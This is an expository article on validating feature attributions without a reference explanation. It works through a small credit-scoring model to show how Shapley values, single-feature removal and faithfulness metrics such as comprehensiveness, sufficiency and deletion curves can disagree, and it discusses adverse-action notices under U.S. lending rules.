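# Validating and adapting feature attributions when no reference explanation exists

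## What a feature attribution is and why no reference answer exists

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to show how much each input mattered to one output. When a model scores a loan application as risky, for example, an attribution might put a 3 beside the applicant's past delinquency and a 2.5 beside her recent credit inquiries. Developers use these numbers to find faults in a model, and auditors use them to check whether it bases decisions on improper grounds. Both want to know whether the numbers are right, but ordinary datasets don't include the correct attribution, which researchers call a reference explanation or ground truth. A lender can eventually compare a predicted default with what the borrower did, but has no such record for an attribution. People therefore check attributions with proxy tests, which replace the missing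 comparison with something measurable.

A model $f$ takes an input $x$ with $d$ features, which may be pixels, words or the fields of a form. An attribution explains a single number derived from the model's output, the score $s(x)$. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the predicted class or its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) orients the score so that a higher value means stronger support for the output being explained. The baseline $x'$ is the input, or distribution of inputs, whose values replace the features that an explainer removes, such as a black image or an average customer. The explainer is the method, sometimes itself a trained network, that produces the attribution vector $\phi$. It is post-hoc when it explains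 a finished model that was not designed to explain itself.

### Five common methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial s/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers to produce saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image relevant to a given class. Its weakness is that it reflects only how the score behaves near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

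Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the entire change in $s$. This illustrates completeness, the axiom that the attributions sum to $s(x) - s(x')$.

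Shapley values also satisfy completeness but come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Begin at the baseline, switch the features one by one to their values in $x$, and note how far the score moves when feature $i$ has its turn. Since that movement can depend on which features went before, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

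Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The formula doesn't define "present", so whoever uses it has to choose a definition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a version called SHAP, in which $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. In practice, Lundberg and Lee approximate this by filling in the absent features from the data as though all features were independent.

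LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies $z$ of the input, each with some components switched off, and scores them with the model. It then fits a linear function $g$ to the scores by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(s(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ lists which components are on and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution, and LIME limits how many can be non-zero to keep the result readable.

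Single-feature removal is the crudest of the five. It replaces feature $i$ with its baseline value, leaves the other features unchanged, and reports the fall in the score, $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus i})$. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses an early form of it, covering one part of an image after another with a grey square and monitoring the classifier's output.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) groups 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, into one family. The methods differ in how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Even methods that differ only in how they summarise influence can give incompatible answers, as a very small model shows.

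### A credit model with nothing hidden

The model is adapted from an example in Shanklin and colleagues, who devised it while discussing the reasons that United States lenders must by law give to people they refuse. It predicts default from four factors, each equal to 1 if present in the application and 0 if absent: short credit history (A), high utilisation of existing credit (B), past delinquency (C) and recent inquiries (D). The score is the log-odds of default,

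$$s = 4AB + 3C + 2.5D ,$$

so that a short history and high utilisation raise it by 4 only when they occur together. (A constant term would shift every score equally and change no attribution.) The applicant has all four factors and the baseline has none. Her score is 9.5 and the baseline's is 0.

A's Shapley value is 2, because switching A on raises the score by 4 if B is already on and by 0 otherwise, and each case occurs in half of all orders. B's value is also 2, by the same reasoning. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 in every order. Under single removal, removing either A or B alone eliminates the joint term and lowers the score from 9.5 to 5.5.

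| Factor | Shapley value | Single removal |
|---|---|---|
| A, short history | 2 | 4 |
| B, high utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| C, delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| D, inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 13.5 |

Suppose the lender can list only two reasons. The top two features are delinquency and inquiries by Shapley value, but short history and high utilisation by single removal. These two rationales (selected sets of features) have no feature in common, even though both vectors are correctly computed from the same formula, applicant and baseline.

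The other methods do not settle which vector is correct. If the formula also holds for fractional values of the factors, Integrated Gradients reproduces the Shapley vector and the plain gradient reproduces the removal vector. LIME can produce either vector or one in between. A linear fit that weights all sixteen on-and-off combinations equally assigns 2 each to A and B, and both coefficients rise towards 4 as the weighting narrows around the applicant's own record.

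The Shapley values add up to the total of 9.5, whereas single removal counts the joint effect twice. This favours the Shapley values only if the goal is to divide the total. For someone who wants to know what would happen if the bank corrected one mistaken entry, single removal gives the right answer. If the bank had misrecorded her utilisation, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the Shapley rationale would. But single removal is not reliable in general. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies when either of two factors is present. When both are present, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so single removal credits neither factor, although together they account for all of it.

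### Two reasons for the missing reference

One reason nobody can produce the correct attribution for a typical model is that the model is opaque. Someone who has every weight of a neural network may still be unable to say what the network does with a given pixel. When an attribution looks odd, the cause may therefore be the model or the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method and artefacts of altering the data.

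The other reason is that "importance" has several meanings. The credit model shows this problem on its own because its formula is fully known. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, which for the applicant is the formula. An attribution has to reduce that formula to four numbers, one per feature, but the term $4AB$ belongs to two features at once. Better tools or simpler models may overcome opacity, but this ambiguity would remain even if we understood the network completely. We can remove it only by deciding what the numbers should mean.

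Even attributions for a purely additive model depend on such a decision. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that benchmarks commonly use a linear model's coefficients as the reference explanation for every input. Lundberg and Lee show that, for independent features, the SHAP value in a linear model is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. For an applicant with exactly average income, the attribution to income is therefore zero under SHAP but the full coefficient under the benchmark convention. The choice of baseline can also change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, for the product $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 from a baseline of (0, 0) but gives everything to the second feature from a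 baseline of (1, 0). Likewise, if the credit baseline were a customer who already had a short history, high utilisation would receive the whole 4.

Axioms do not settle which attribution is correct, because different sets of axioms support different methods. Lundberg and Lee prove that, within the class of additive attributions, only Shapley values satisfy their three conditions, once the treatment of absent features is fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for Integrated Gradients from a different list. They compare the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the entire change, while the Shapley method splits it evenly, and they write that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out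 that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and they supply four new sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class. A practitioner can use such a theorem to find which method follows from the properties she wants, but she has to choose those properties on other grounds.

Even without a reference answer, some attributions are better than others. All the methods above give delinquency 3 in the credit model, and a vector that gave it 0 would be wrong on any of these readings. With a fixed baseline, a feature that the model never uses gets zero. Under SHAP's original definition, such a feature can get credit. For example, if a postcode always matched delinquency in the data, knowing the postcode would change the expected score as much as knowing the delinquency, and the two would share the credit equally. Whether that is an error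 depends on whether the attribution is meant to describe what the model computes or what we can learn from its inputs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents the model's behaviour, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that an explanation can have either without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing ones, but these may not reflect how the model reached its output. Where an explanation carries legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because nothing in it would make people doubt it.

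The distinction matters when evaluators use human judgement as the reference. Annotators can draw a box around the object in a photograph, or underline the words that make a review negative, and an evaluator can then measure how much of the attribution falls inside the marks. But the marks record what a person would rely on, which may differ from what the model relies on. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' images, of a cabbage butterfly, the attribution also highlights pixels on the leaf. A score based on the box would count those pixels against the explainer even if the classifier does rely on leaves.

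Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier for which human annotations would be a misleading reference. It sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME picked out words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. No annotator asked to mark the relevant words would choose it. An explainer that highlighted theological vocabulary would agree better with the annotators, but it would hide what the classifier's owner most needed to know, that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either topic.

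Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) state the objection in general terms in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly through different internal processes. A reference fixed for each input is the same for every model in the set, so the same explanation scores best for all of them. Agreement with annotators is still worth measuring to learn whether people will find an explanation sensible. If a model relies on the same features as people, an explanation can both match the annotations and describe the model accurately, but agreement alone cannot show that the model relies on those features.

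### Four explanations of one diabetes prediction

Explainers also give conflicting attributions for trained models, not just toy formulas. Rawal, Fu and colleagues applied four explainers to a single positive prediction from a neural network trained to predict diabetes from the Pima Indians dataset, a standard collection of patient measurements. The gradient ranked the Diabetes Pedigree Function, a number summarising family history, first. SHAP ranked glucose first, pushing towards diabetes, and gave body mass index a negative value, pushing away from it. LIME gave glucose and body mass index positive values and insulin a negative one. Integrated Gradients also gave glucose and body mass index positive values, but gave its negative value to blood pressure.

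A doctor reading the SHAP output would conclude that the patient's weight had counted against the diagnosis, but she would conclude the opposite from either of the last two outputs. Both readings could be correct. For instance, a below-average body mass index would lower the patient's score relative to an average patient's, even in a model whose score rises with body mass. The published figure does not show whether that happened here, and the network has no formula to check.

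Rawal, Fu and colleagues have a test that ranks the four methods. It measures how well one can use the features with the largest attributions to recover the model's prediction from its predictions for similar patients. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scores 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. These differences are small for a single patient, since one neighbour more or less changes the score by 0.2. The test also selects features by the size of their attributions and ignores the signs, so SHAP's top score does not answer the doctor's question about body mass index.

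## Stating what the attribution claims

In the Shapley vector for the refused loan applicant, her short credit history (A) has a value of 2. Testing that number requires first deciding what it means. As a prediction that the log-odds of default would fall by 2 if she had a longer history and nothing else changed, it is false, because they would fall by 4. As A's share of the 9.5 points between her and the baseline, it is correct by the rule that Shapley values use to divide a total. A lender may also ignore the size of the number and use the vector only to pick the top two factors for a letter. The claim is then about the pair, perhaps that the score depends on those two factors, or that they are enough to keep it high. A correctly calculated attribution can therefore pass a test of one reading and fail a test of another.

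### Infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Infidelity suits an attribution that someone reads as a prediction of score changes. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, it is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x) - s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a perturbation, the amount the tester subtracts from each feature, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which she draws perturbations. The product $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in the model's score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the two, so 0 is a perfect result.

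Suppose she removes one of the applicant's factors at a time, each with equal probability. The single-removal vector (4, 4, 3, 2.5) scores 0. The Shapley vector (2, 2, 3, 2.5) scores 2, because it is off by 2 for both A and high utilisation (B). If she removes all four factors at once, the Shapley vector predicts the fall of 9.5 exactly, while the single-removal vector predicts 13.5 and scores 16. So infidelity isn't a complete test until she has chosen $\mu$.

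Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to a rationale $R$:

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}),$$

where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the rationale and $x^{R}$ is the input with nothing but the rationale. High comprehensiveness supports the claim that the score depends on the features in $R$. Low sufficiency supports the claim that those features are enough (the name is awkward, since the number measures a loss). Both criteria come from work on text, where the tester deletes or keeps words and the score is the probability of the predicted class. For the applicant, removing a factor means setting it to 0, and the score is the log-odds.

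With the all-zero baseline, a Shapley explainer selects the rationale {C, D}, delinquency and recent inquiries. If the baseline customer already had high utilisation, it would select {A, C}, short history and delinquency. Removing A and C lowers the score by 7, leaving only the 2.5 from inquiries, while removing C and D lowers it by 5.5, leaving the joint term of 4. Keeping only A and C gives a score of 3, a loss of 6.5, because A adds nothing without B. Keeping only C and D gives 5.5, a loss of 4.

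| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 7 | 6.5 |
| {C, D} | 5.5 | 4 |
| {A, B} | 4 | 5.5 |

Comprehensiveness ranks {A, C} above {C, D}, and sufficiency ranks them the other way round. The choice of scale doesn't explain the disagreement, because probability rises whenever log-odds do, so converting between them would preserve both orders. The two criteria apply the same function to complementary sets. Removing a set is the same as keeping everything else, so the comprehensiveness of {A, B} must equal the sufficiency of {C, D}, as the table shows.

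The strongest individual factors may not form the strongest set. Single removal selects the pair {A, B}, which has the lowest comprehensiveness of any pair. Removing either A or B alone lowers the model's output by 4, but removing both also lowers it by only 4.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also rank attributions differently from the other two criteria. They construct another four-feature score and three attribution vectors, each of which ranks first under a different criterion.

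### The parts of a test

To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write every criterion in a common form, which they call a faithfulness functional:

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big].$$

The explanation $e$ is either an attribution vector or a rationale. The distribution $\nu$ determines which comparisons the tester makes, and each comparison $\omega$ supplies an altered input $x'$ to compare with $x$. The rule $\ell$ assesses the model's response, usually by computing a number from the scores $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ that is larger when the response supports the explanation. The rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines these assessments, most often by averaging them. For infidelity, the altered input is $x - I$, the assessment is minus the squared gap, and the aggregation is the mean. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, so it needs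 no averaging.

They translate eight published criteria into this form and sort them into three families. Each translation must rank explanations exactly as the original criterion does.

| Family | Criterion | Altered input | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Chosen perturbations | Small squared gap between predicted and observed change |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets of a fixed size, set to baseline | Summed attributions correlate with falls in the score |
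| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Large fall |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features disturbed, in growing sets | Large average fall |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Large change in either direction |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Small fall |
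| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | High average score |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | Small change in either direction |

Criteria in the same family still differ in ways that matter to a user. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the faithfulness correlation unchanged but makes infidelity much worse, so only infidelity tests the size of the attributions. Prediction gap and comprehensiveness can disagree about a feature that lowers the applicant's risk, such as long employment. Disturbing it may change the score considerably, which counts in an explanation's favor under the prediction gap, but removing it raises the score, which counts against a rationale under comprehensiveness.

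The choice of comparisons can reverse the ranking of two attributions under a single criterion. With subsets of one factor, the faithfulness correlation on the credit model is 1 for the single-removal vector and −0.75 for the Shapley vector. With subsets of two, it is −0.34 for single removal and 0.45 for Shapley. An audit that gives only the metric's name therefore omits the subset size, which determined the ranking here.

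The scheme covers tests that query a fixed model, but not tests that retrain the model after removing features, which need more than a pair of scores.

### Why faithfulness does not settle the claim

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. The set {A, C} is better than {C, D} as a statement of what the score depends on, but worse as a statement of what keeps the score high. A reader can't tell from the set alone which statement the lender meant, so the purpose of the explanation has to determine it.

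Noise cannot fully explain why the metrics disagree. If they were noisy measures of one quantity, their disagreements should shrink as measurement improves. In the credit model, the formula is known and each score is exact, yet the two orders still conflict. Real evaluations do contain noise, for instance when a tester draws too few perturbations, and the statistical reliability of a metric needs separate checks.

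The metrics might also measure different concepts under one name, as rival definitions of fairness arguably do. One person might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the named features, while another might require only that removing those features lowers the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues respond that all eight criteria share a standard of accuracy because they use the same evidence, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

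This answer is weaker than the one to the sceptic about noise, because their functional covers only criteria that use the model through those scores. A criterion based on internal computation could not have appeared in the table, so the agreement partly results from how the criteria were selected, though they do restrict their conclusion to measures of this kind. The argument that accuracy needs a definite claim doesn't depend on the table and would hold even if the field also contained rival concepts. Someone who knew that faithfulness meant agreement with the internal computation would still have to say whether a rationale listed everything the computation used or only enough to produce the result.

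### Telling refused borrowers why

United States lenders face this choice as a legal matter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, usually in an adverse action notice. Under the official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

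These duties remain in force. A CFPB rule that took effect in July 2026 made three changes to Regulation B, none of which concerns the notices. The law firm Cooley lists the changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable ways to select reasons. A lender may find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants at or slightly above the passing score or of all applicants. Both examples suit a traditional scorecard, on which each factor earns its own points. The credit model has no separate points for short history, because the effect of short history depends on utilisation.

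In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo propose a procedure for models with such interactions. They choose a reference profile that the lender would approve and calculate the difference in log-odds between it and the refused applicant. They then use the Shapley formula, with the reference as baseline, to divide this difference among the factors. The factors with the largest contributions become the reasons for refusal.

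Nair and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 customers, with a neural network that predicts default. They set every predictor in the reference profile to its 75th percentile, which gives a default probability of 0.016, far below the approval cut-off of 0.25. One refused applicant has a probability of 0.294. In log-odds, this is only about 0.22 above the cut-off, but the procedure divides the entire gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. It attributes 59.5% of that gap to the age of the applicant's credit and 31.2% to inquiries in the past year. These shares describe what separates the applicant from an excellent customer, which may differ from what kept the applicant from being approved.

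Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the cut-off suits this setting. A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approving it. The CFPB's first example uses applicants near the passing score. Congress intended the notices partly to educate people, so that they could see where they fell short or correct mistakes in their records. The regulation permits such a reference but does not require it, since the CFPB's other example averages over all applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that neither example uses the decision boundary itself as the reference.

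When features interact, even the average of marginal applicants can lie away from the boundary. If half of them have only a short history and half have only high utilisation, the joint term adds nothing to any of their scores. Their average profile has one half of each factor, so the joint term adds $4 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 1$ to its score.

Proximity to the cut-off also does not determine a unique reference. Suppose the lender approves scores of 4 or less. A customer with short history and delinquency scores 3, and one with short history and high utilisation scores 4, so both pass narrowly. The refused applicant's reasons are utilisation (4) and inquiries (2.5) when compared with the first customer, but delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5) when compared with the second.

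A lender can average the attributions over several references, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) does with a weighted mean. Weighting these two customers equally would give inquiries 2.5, utilisation 2 and delinquency 1.5. The contributions still add up exactly to the average gap, but that paper cautions that an exact sum does not show that the lender chose suitable references. Nair and colleagues also note that a lender who tailors the reference to each applicant may find it hard to explain to many customers why the comparison differs.

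How the attribution treats interactions is harder to justify from the setting. Shanklin and colleagues show that picking the top Shapley factors amounts to maximising a form of faithfulness correlation. To compute it, they replace groups of the applicant's factors with reference values, weight the groups in a particular way, and correlate the fall in the score with the fraction of the notice's factors in each group. With the all-zero baseline, a two-reason notice to the credit applicant would have a correlation of 0.69 for {C, D}, 0.60 for {A, C} and 0.43 for {A, B}.

 

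The claim behind the procedure is therefore that the named factors carry the largest shares of the gap, which may not be what "principal reasons" means. Shapley values are better suited to dividing a total, but the notice doesn't report amounts, so the applicant never sees shares that have to add up. The notice's educational purpose favours naming the factors whose correction would help her most, and {C, D} omits them, but single removal is not reliable enough in general to replace the Shapley ranking. Shanklin and colleagues leave the meaning of "principal reasons" open, and the CFPB's text doesn't seem to settle it.

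Two workarounds reduce the problem but don't solve it. This applicant has only four adverse factors, so the lender could name them all. It could also merge short history and utilisation into one factor, which would then receive the full 4 and rank first. Nair and colleagues also merge strongly correlated predictors, but for a different reason. Switching them separately can create combinations unlike those of any real customer, and the model is unreliable for such combinations.

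Merging contributions can change the reasons given in the notice. For a second refused applicant, the two largest separate contributions both come from measures of late payment, at 31.3% and 28.9% of the gap. After merging, late payment receives 75.7% and the age of the applicant's credit becomes the second reason. But a merged factor may be too vague to act on. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of a revolving-credit group, whose contribution doesn't distinguish high utilisation from a high balance or a low limit.

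### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Everything so far concerns what the model does with its inputs. Doctors, scientists and borrowers often want to know about the world as well, and an attribution that describes the model accurately can mislead them. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* with a feature $X_2$ that is independent of the outcome $Y$. The other feature is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best linear model is $X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ perfectly. It uses $X_2$ only to cancel unwanted variation in $X_1$, and statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Age can play this role when a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, because normal blood pressure changes with age.

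Suppose $Y = 5$, $X_2 = 2$ and $X_1 = 3$. If a tester sets the $X_2$ field to 0 and leaves $X_1$ unchanged, the output falls from 5 to 3, so an attribution of 2 correctly predicts the model's response. But if $X_2$ itself became 0 in the world, $X_1$ would rise to 5 and the output would not change. Someone who knew only $X_2$ would also know nothing about $Y$. The attribution of 2 is therefore wrong as evidence of either a real-world effect or an association with the outcome.

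Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and common versions of SHAP all give importance to suppressors. Removal tests don't expose the problem, because removing $X_2$ makes the model's predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues propose that, for many uses, a method must have the statistical association property, meaning that a non-zero attribution always indicates that the feature is associated with the outcome. Attributions that give importance to suppressors may still describe the model accurately, but the result counts against using them, without further evidence, to discover the causes of a disease or to conclude that a hiring model uses information in a protected attribute.

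They blame a habit of designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards, so that the method determines which problem gets solved. They propose starting with what users need to know and turning that into a formal problem. Developers would design a method only after that, then analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers before improving secondary qualities such as robustness. A developer who wants to prune unused inputs, a doctor worried about spurious features and a regulator checking for discrimination would end up with different formal problems. Some of these may be unsolvable with the available information. For example, advice on which real-world changes would alter an outcome generally requires a causal model of the data, which observational records alone cannot supply. Sarpong and Commey likewise warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions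 that people rarely state.

### Writing the claim down first

Anyone who computes the scores before stating the claim can choose the claim that makes the result look best. A vendor whose explainer produced {A, C} could report comprehensiveness, and a competitor with {C, D} could report sufficiency. Recording the following points beforehand prevents this. The examples assume that the refused applicant will use the attribution to look for mistakes in her record.

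1. **Intended use.** Name the person who will act on the attribution and the action she will take. Here the applicant checks the entries with the largest numbers.
2. **Claim.** Write a sentence that could turn out false, and make clear whether it concerns the model or the world. For instance: "If this entry is wrong, correcting it alone will lower the model's log-odds by the stated amount."
3. **Baseline.** Give the replacement values and the reason for them. A mistaken entry should change to its correct value, which is 0 in the credit model, and not to a population average.
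4. **Comparisons.** List which features change together and how much weight each change receives. This claim calls for changing one entry at a time. A claim about several mistakes would need joint changes as well.
5. **Assessment and aggregation.** Choose how to score each response, how to combine the scores, and what result would count as failure. The squared gap fits a claim about amounts. If one badly wrong number could send the applicant to the wrong entry, the largest gap is a better summary than the mean, and a tolerance of 0.5 would reject the Shapley vector, which is wrong by 2 for both short history and utilisation.

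## Testing an attribution by removing features

If an attribution implies that a score depends on certain features, a tester can take those features away and see whether the score falls. Comprehensiveness does this once, for one set of features. A deletion curve extends the test to the whole ranking:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Choose the value that will replace each removed feature.
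3. Replace the top feature and record the model's score. Then replace the second feature as well, and continue until none is left.
4. Average the recorded scores, which is roughly the area under the curve. A lower average is better, because it means that the score fell early.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random rankings and compare the averages.

People who work on images call this pixel-flipping. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) observe that researchers often use it to show that their new explainer is better, but usually try only one version of the test.

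### Deletion and insertion on the credit model

The Shapley vector ranks the refused applicant's factors in the order delinquency (C), inquiries (D), short history (A) and high utilisation (B), while single removal ranks them A, B, C, D. A and B tie in both vectors, but swapping them changes neither curve. Each removed factor is replaced with 0.

| Factors removed | Shapley order | Single-removal order |
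|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The Shapley order has the lower mean. Single removal loses at its second step, because B contributes nothing once A has gone.

The gap between 4.0 and 4.6 alone makes the Shapley order look better than it is. The average over all 24 possible orders is 4.08, so the Shapley order barely beats a random ranking. The single-removal order does worse than a random ranking, and only two of the 24 orders have a higher mean. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends also comparing against the best order that a brute-force search can find. Here that order is A, C, D, B, with a mean of 3.5. It puts A first and B last, although the formula treats them identically, so an explainer that gives equal credit to equal factors would produce it only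 by breaking a tie in an odd way.

The lower mean shows that the score falls sooner, on average, when the tester removes factors in the Shapley order. It does not show that the Shapley values are correct, because the calculation uses only their order. Values of 400, 300, 2 and 1 for C, D, A and B would also give a mean of 4.0. The result is also not evidence against using single removal to predict what happens when the bank corrects one entry, since the deletion curve tests one-entry changes only at its first step.

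For an insertion curve, the tester instead starts from the baseline and restores features, highest attribution first. A higher mean is better. The Shapley order gives 0, 3, 5.5, 5.5 and 9.5, with a mean of 4.7, the highest of any order. The single-removal order gives 0, 0, 4, 7 and 9.5, with a mean of 4.1. The random average is again 4.08. The Shapley order is therefore the best by insertion but close to average by deletion, which fits the earlier finding that {C, D} is better at keeping the score high than at accounting for what lowers it.

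If the replacement values stay the same, restoring the most important features first produces the same altered inputs as removing the least important first. Blücher and colleagues combine removing the least important first with deletion in a measure called symmetric relevance gain, which is the gap between the two curves. For the applicant, the gap is 4.7 − 4.0 = 0.7 for the Shapley order and 4.1 − 4.6 = −0.5 for the single-removal order. The gap averages zero for random orders whatever the replacement, so it is easier to interpret than either mean alone.

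The faithfulness correlation compares the summed attributions of the removed features with the fall in the score, so it depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. On the credit model, the correlation is higher for single removal when the tester removes one factor at a time, but higher for the Shapley vector when she removes two. The gap widens when she removes three, with a correlation of 0.95 for the Shapley vector and −0.92 for single removal. A test that removes most of the input is therefore unreliable for a tester who expects one feature to change at a time.

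### Choices that change the verdict

The number of features removed has a similar effect on deletion. After one removal, the single-removal order looks better because it has lowered the score to 5.5, compared with 6.5 for the Shapley order. After two, the Shapley order is ahead, with a score of 4 compared with 5.5. If a notice will name only two reasons, the curve after the second removal has little bearing on the notice's quality.

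Grouping features can remove the disagreement. If the lender merges short history and utilisation into one factor, both methods produce the same curve: 9.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0. In images, testers usually group pixels into patches, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so removing a single pixel has little effect.

The choice between probability and log-odds can also change which order does better. The credit formula leaves out its constant. If the constant is −7, the baseline customer has a 0.1% probability of default and the applicant 92%. With the same two orders, the mean probability is then 0.270 for the Shapley order and 0.260 for single removal, which reverses their ranking. Converting log-odds to probability preserves the ranking of individual scores but can reverse the ranking of averages. Here the first removal dominates the average, because it lowers the probability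 to 0.18 in the single-removal order but only to 0.38 in the Shapley order.

Choosing the replacement value usually takes the most thought. Zero is simple, but it may be impossible for that feature or have a meaning of its own. For example, a black patch is informative in a photograph of snow but nearly invisible in one taken at night. The mean avoids extremes but can still produce unrealistic inputs, such as a flat grey patch or a customer with 0.5 delinquencies. Blurring preserves broad shapes and colours, so it removes less information. Values sampled from other data are individually realistic, but a patch from another photograph may contain part of another object and push the classifier towards that object's class.

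Sampling also requires deciding whether the replacement values should fit the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish marginal replacement, which ignores those features, from conditional replacement, which draws values that fit them. The two agree only when the features are independent. Suppose that 30% of all customers have a short history, but 90% of those with high utilisation do. Removing the applicant's short history lowers her score by 4 if the replacement is zero, by 2.8 on average if it is a marginal draw, and by 0.4 on average if it is a draw conditional on her high utilisation. If 10% of customers have a past delinquency, independently of everything else, removing hers lowers the score by 3 if the replacement is zero and by 2.7 on average with either kind of draw. The conditional draw reverses the ranking of the two factors. It keeps the altered record realistic, but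 does so by restoring most of the information the tester meant to remove.

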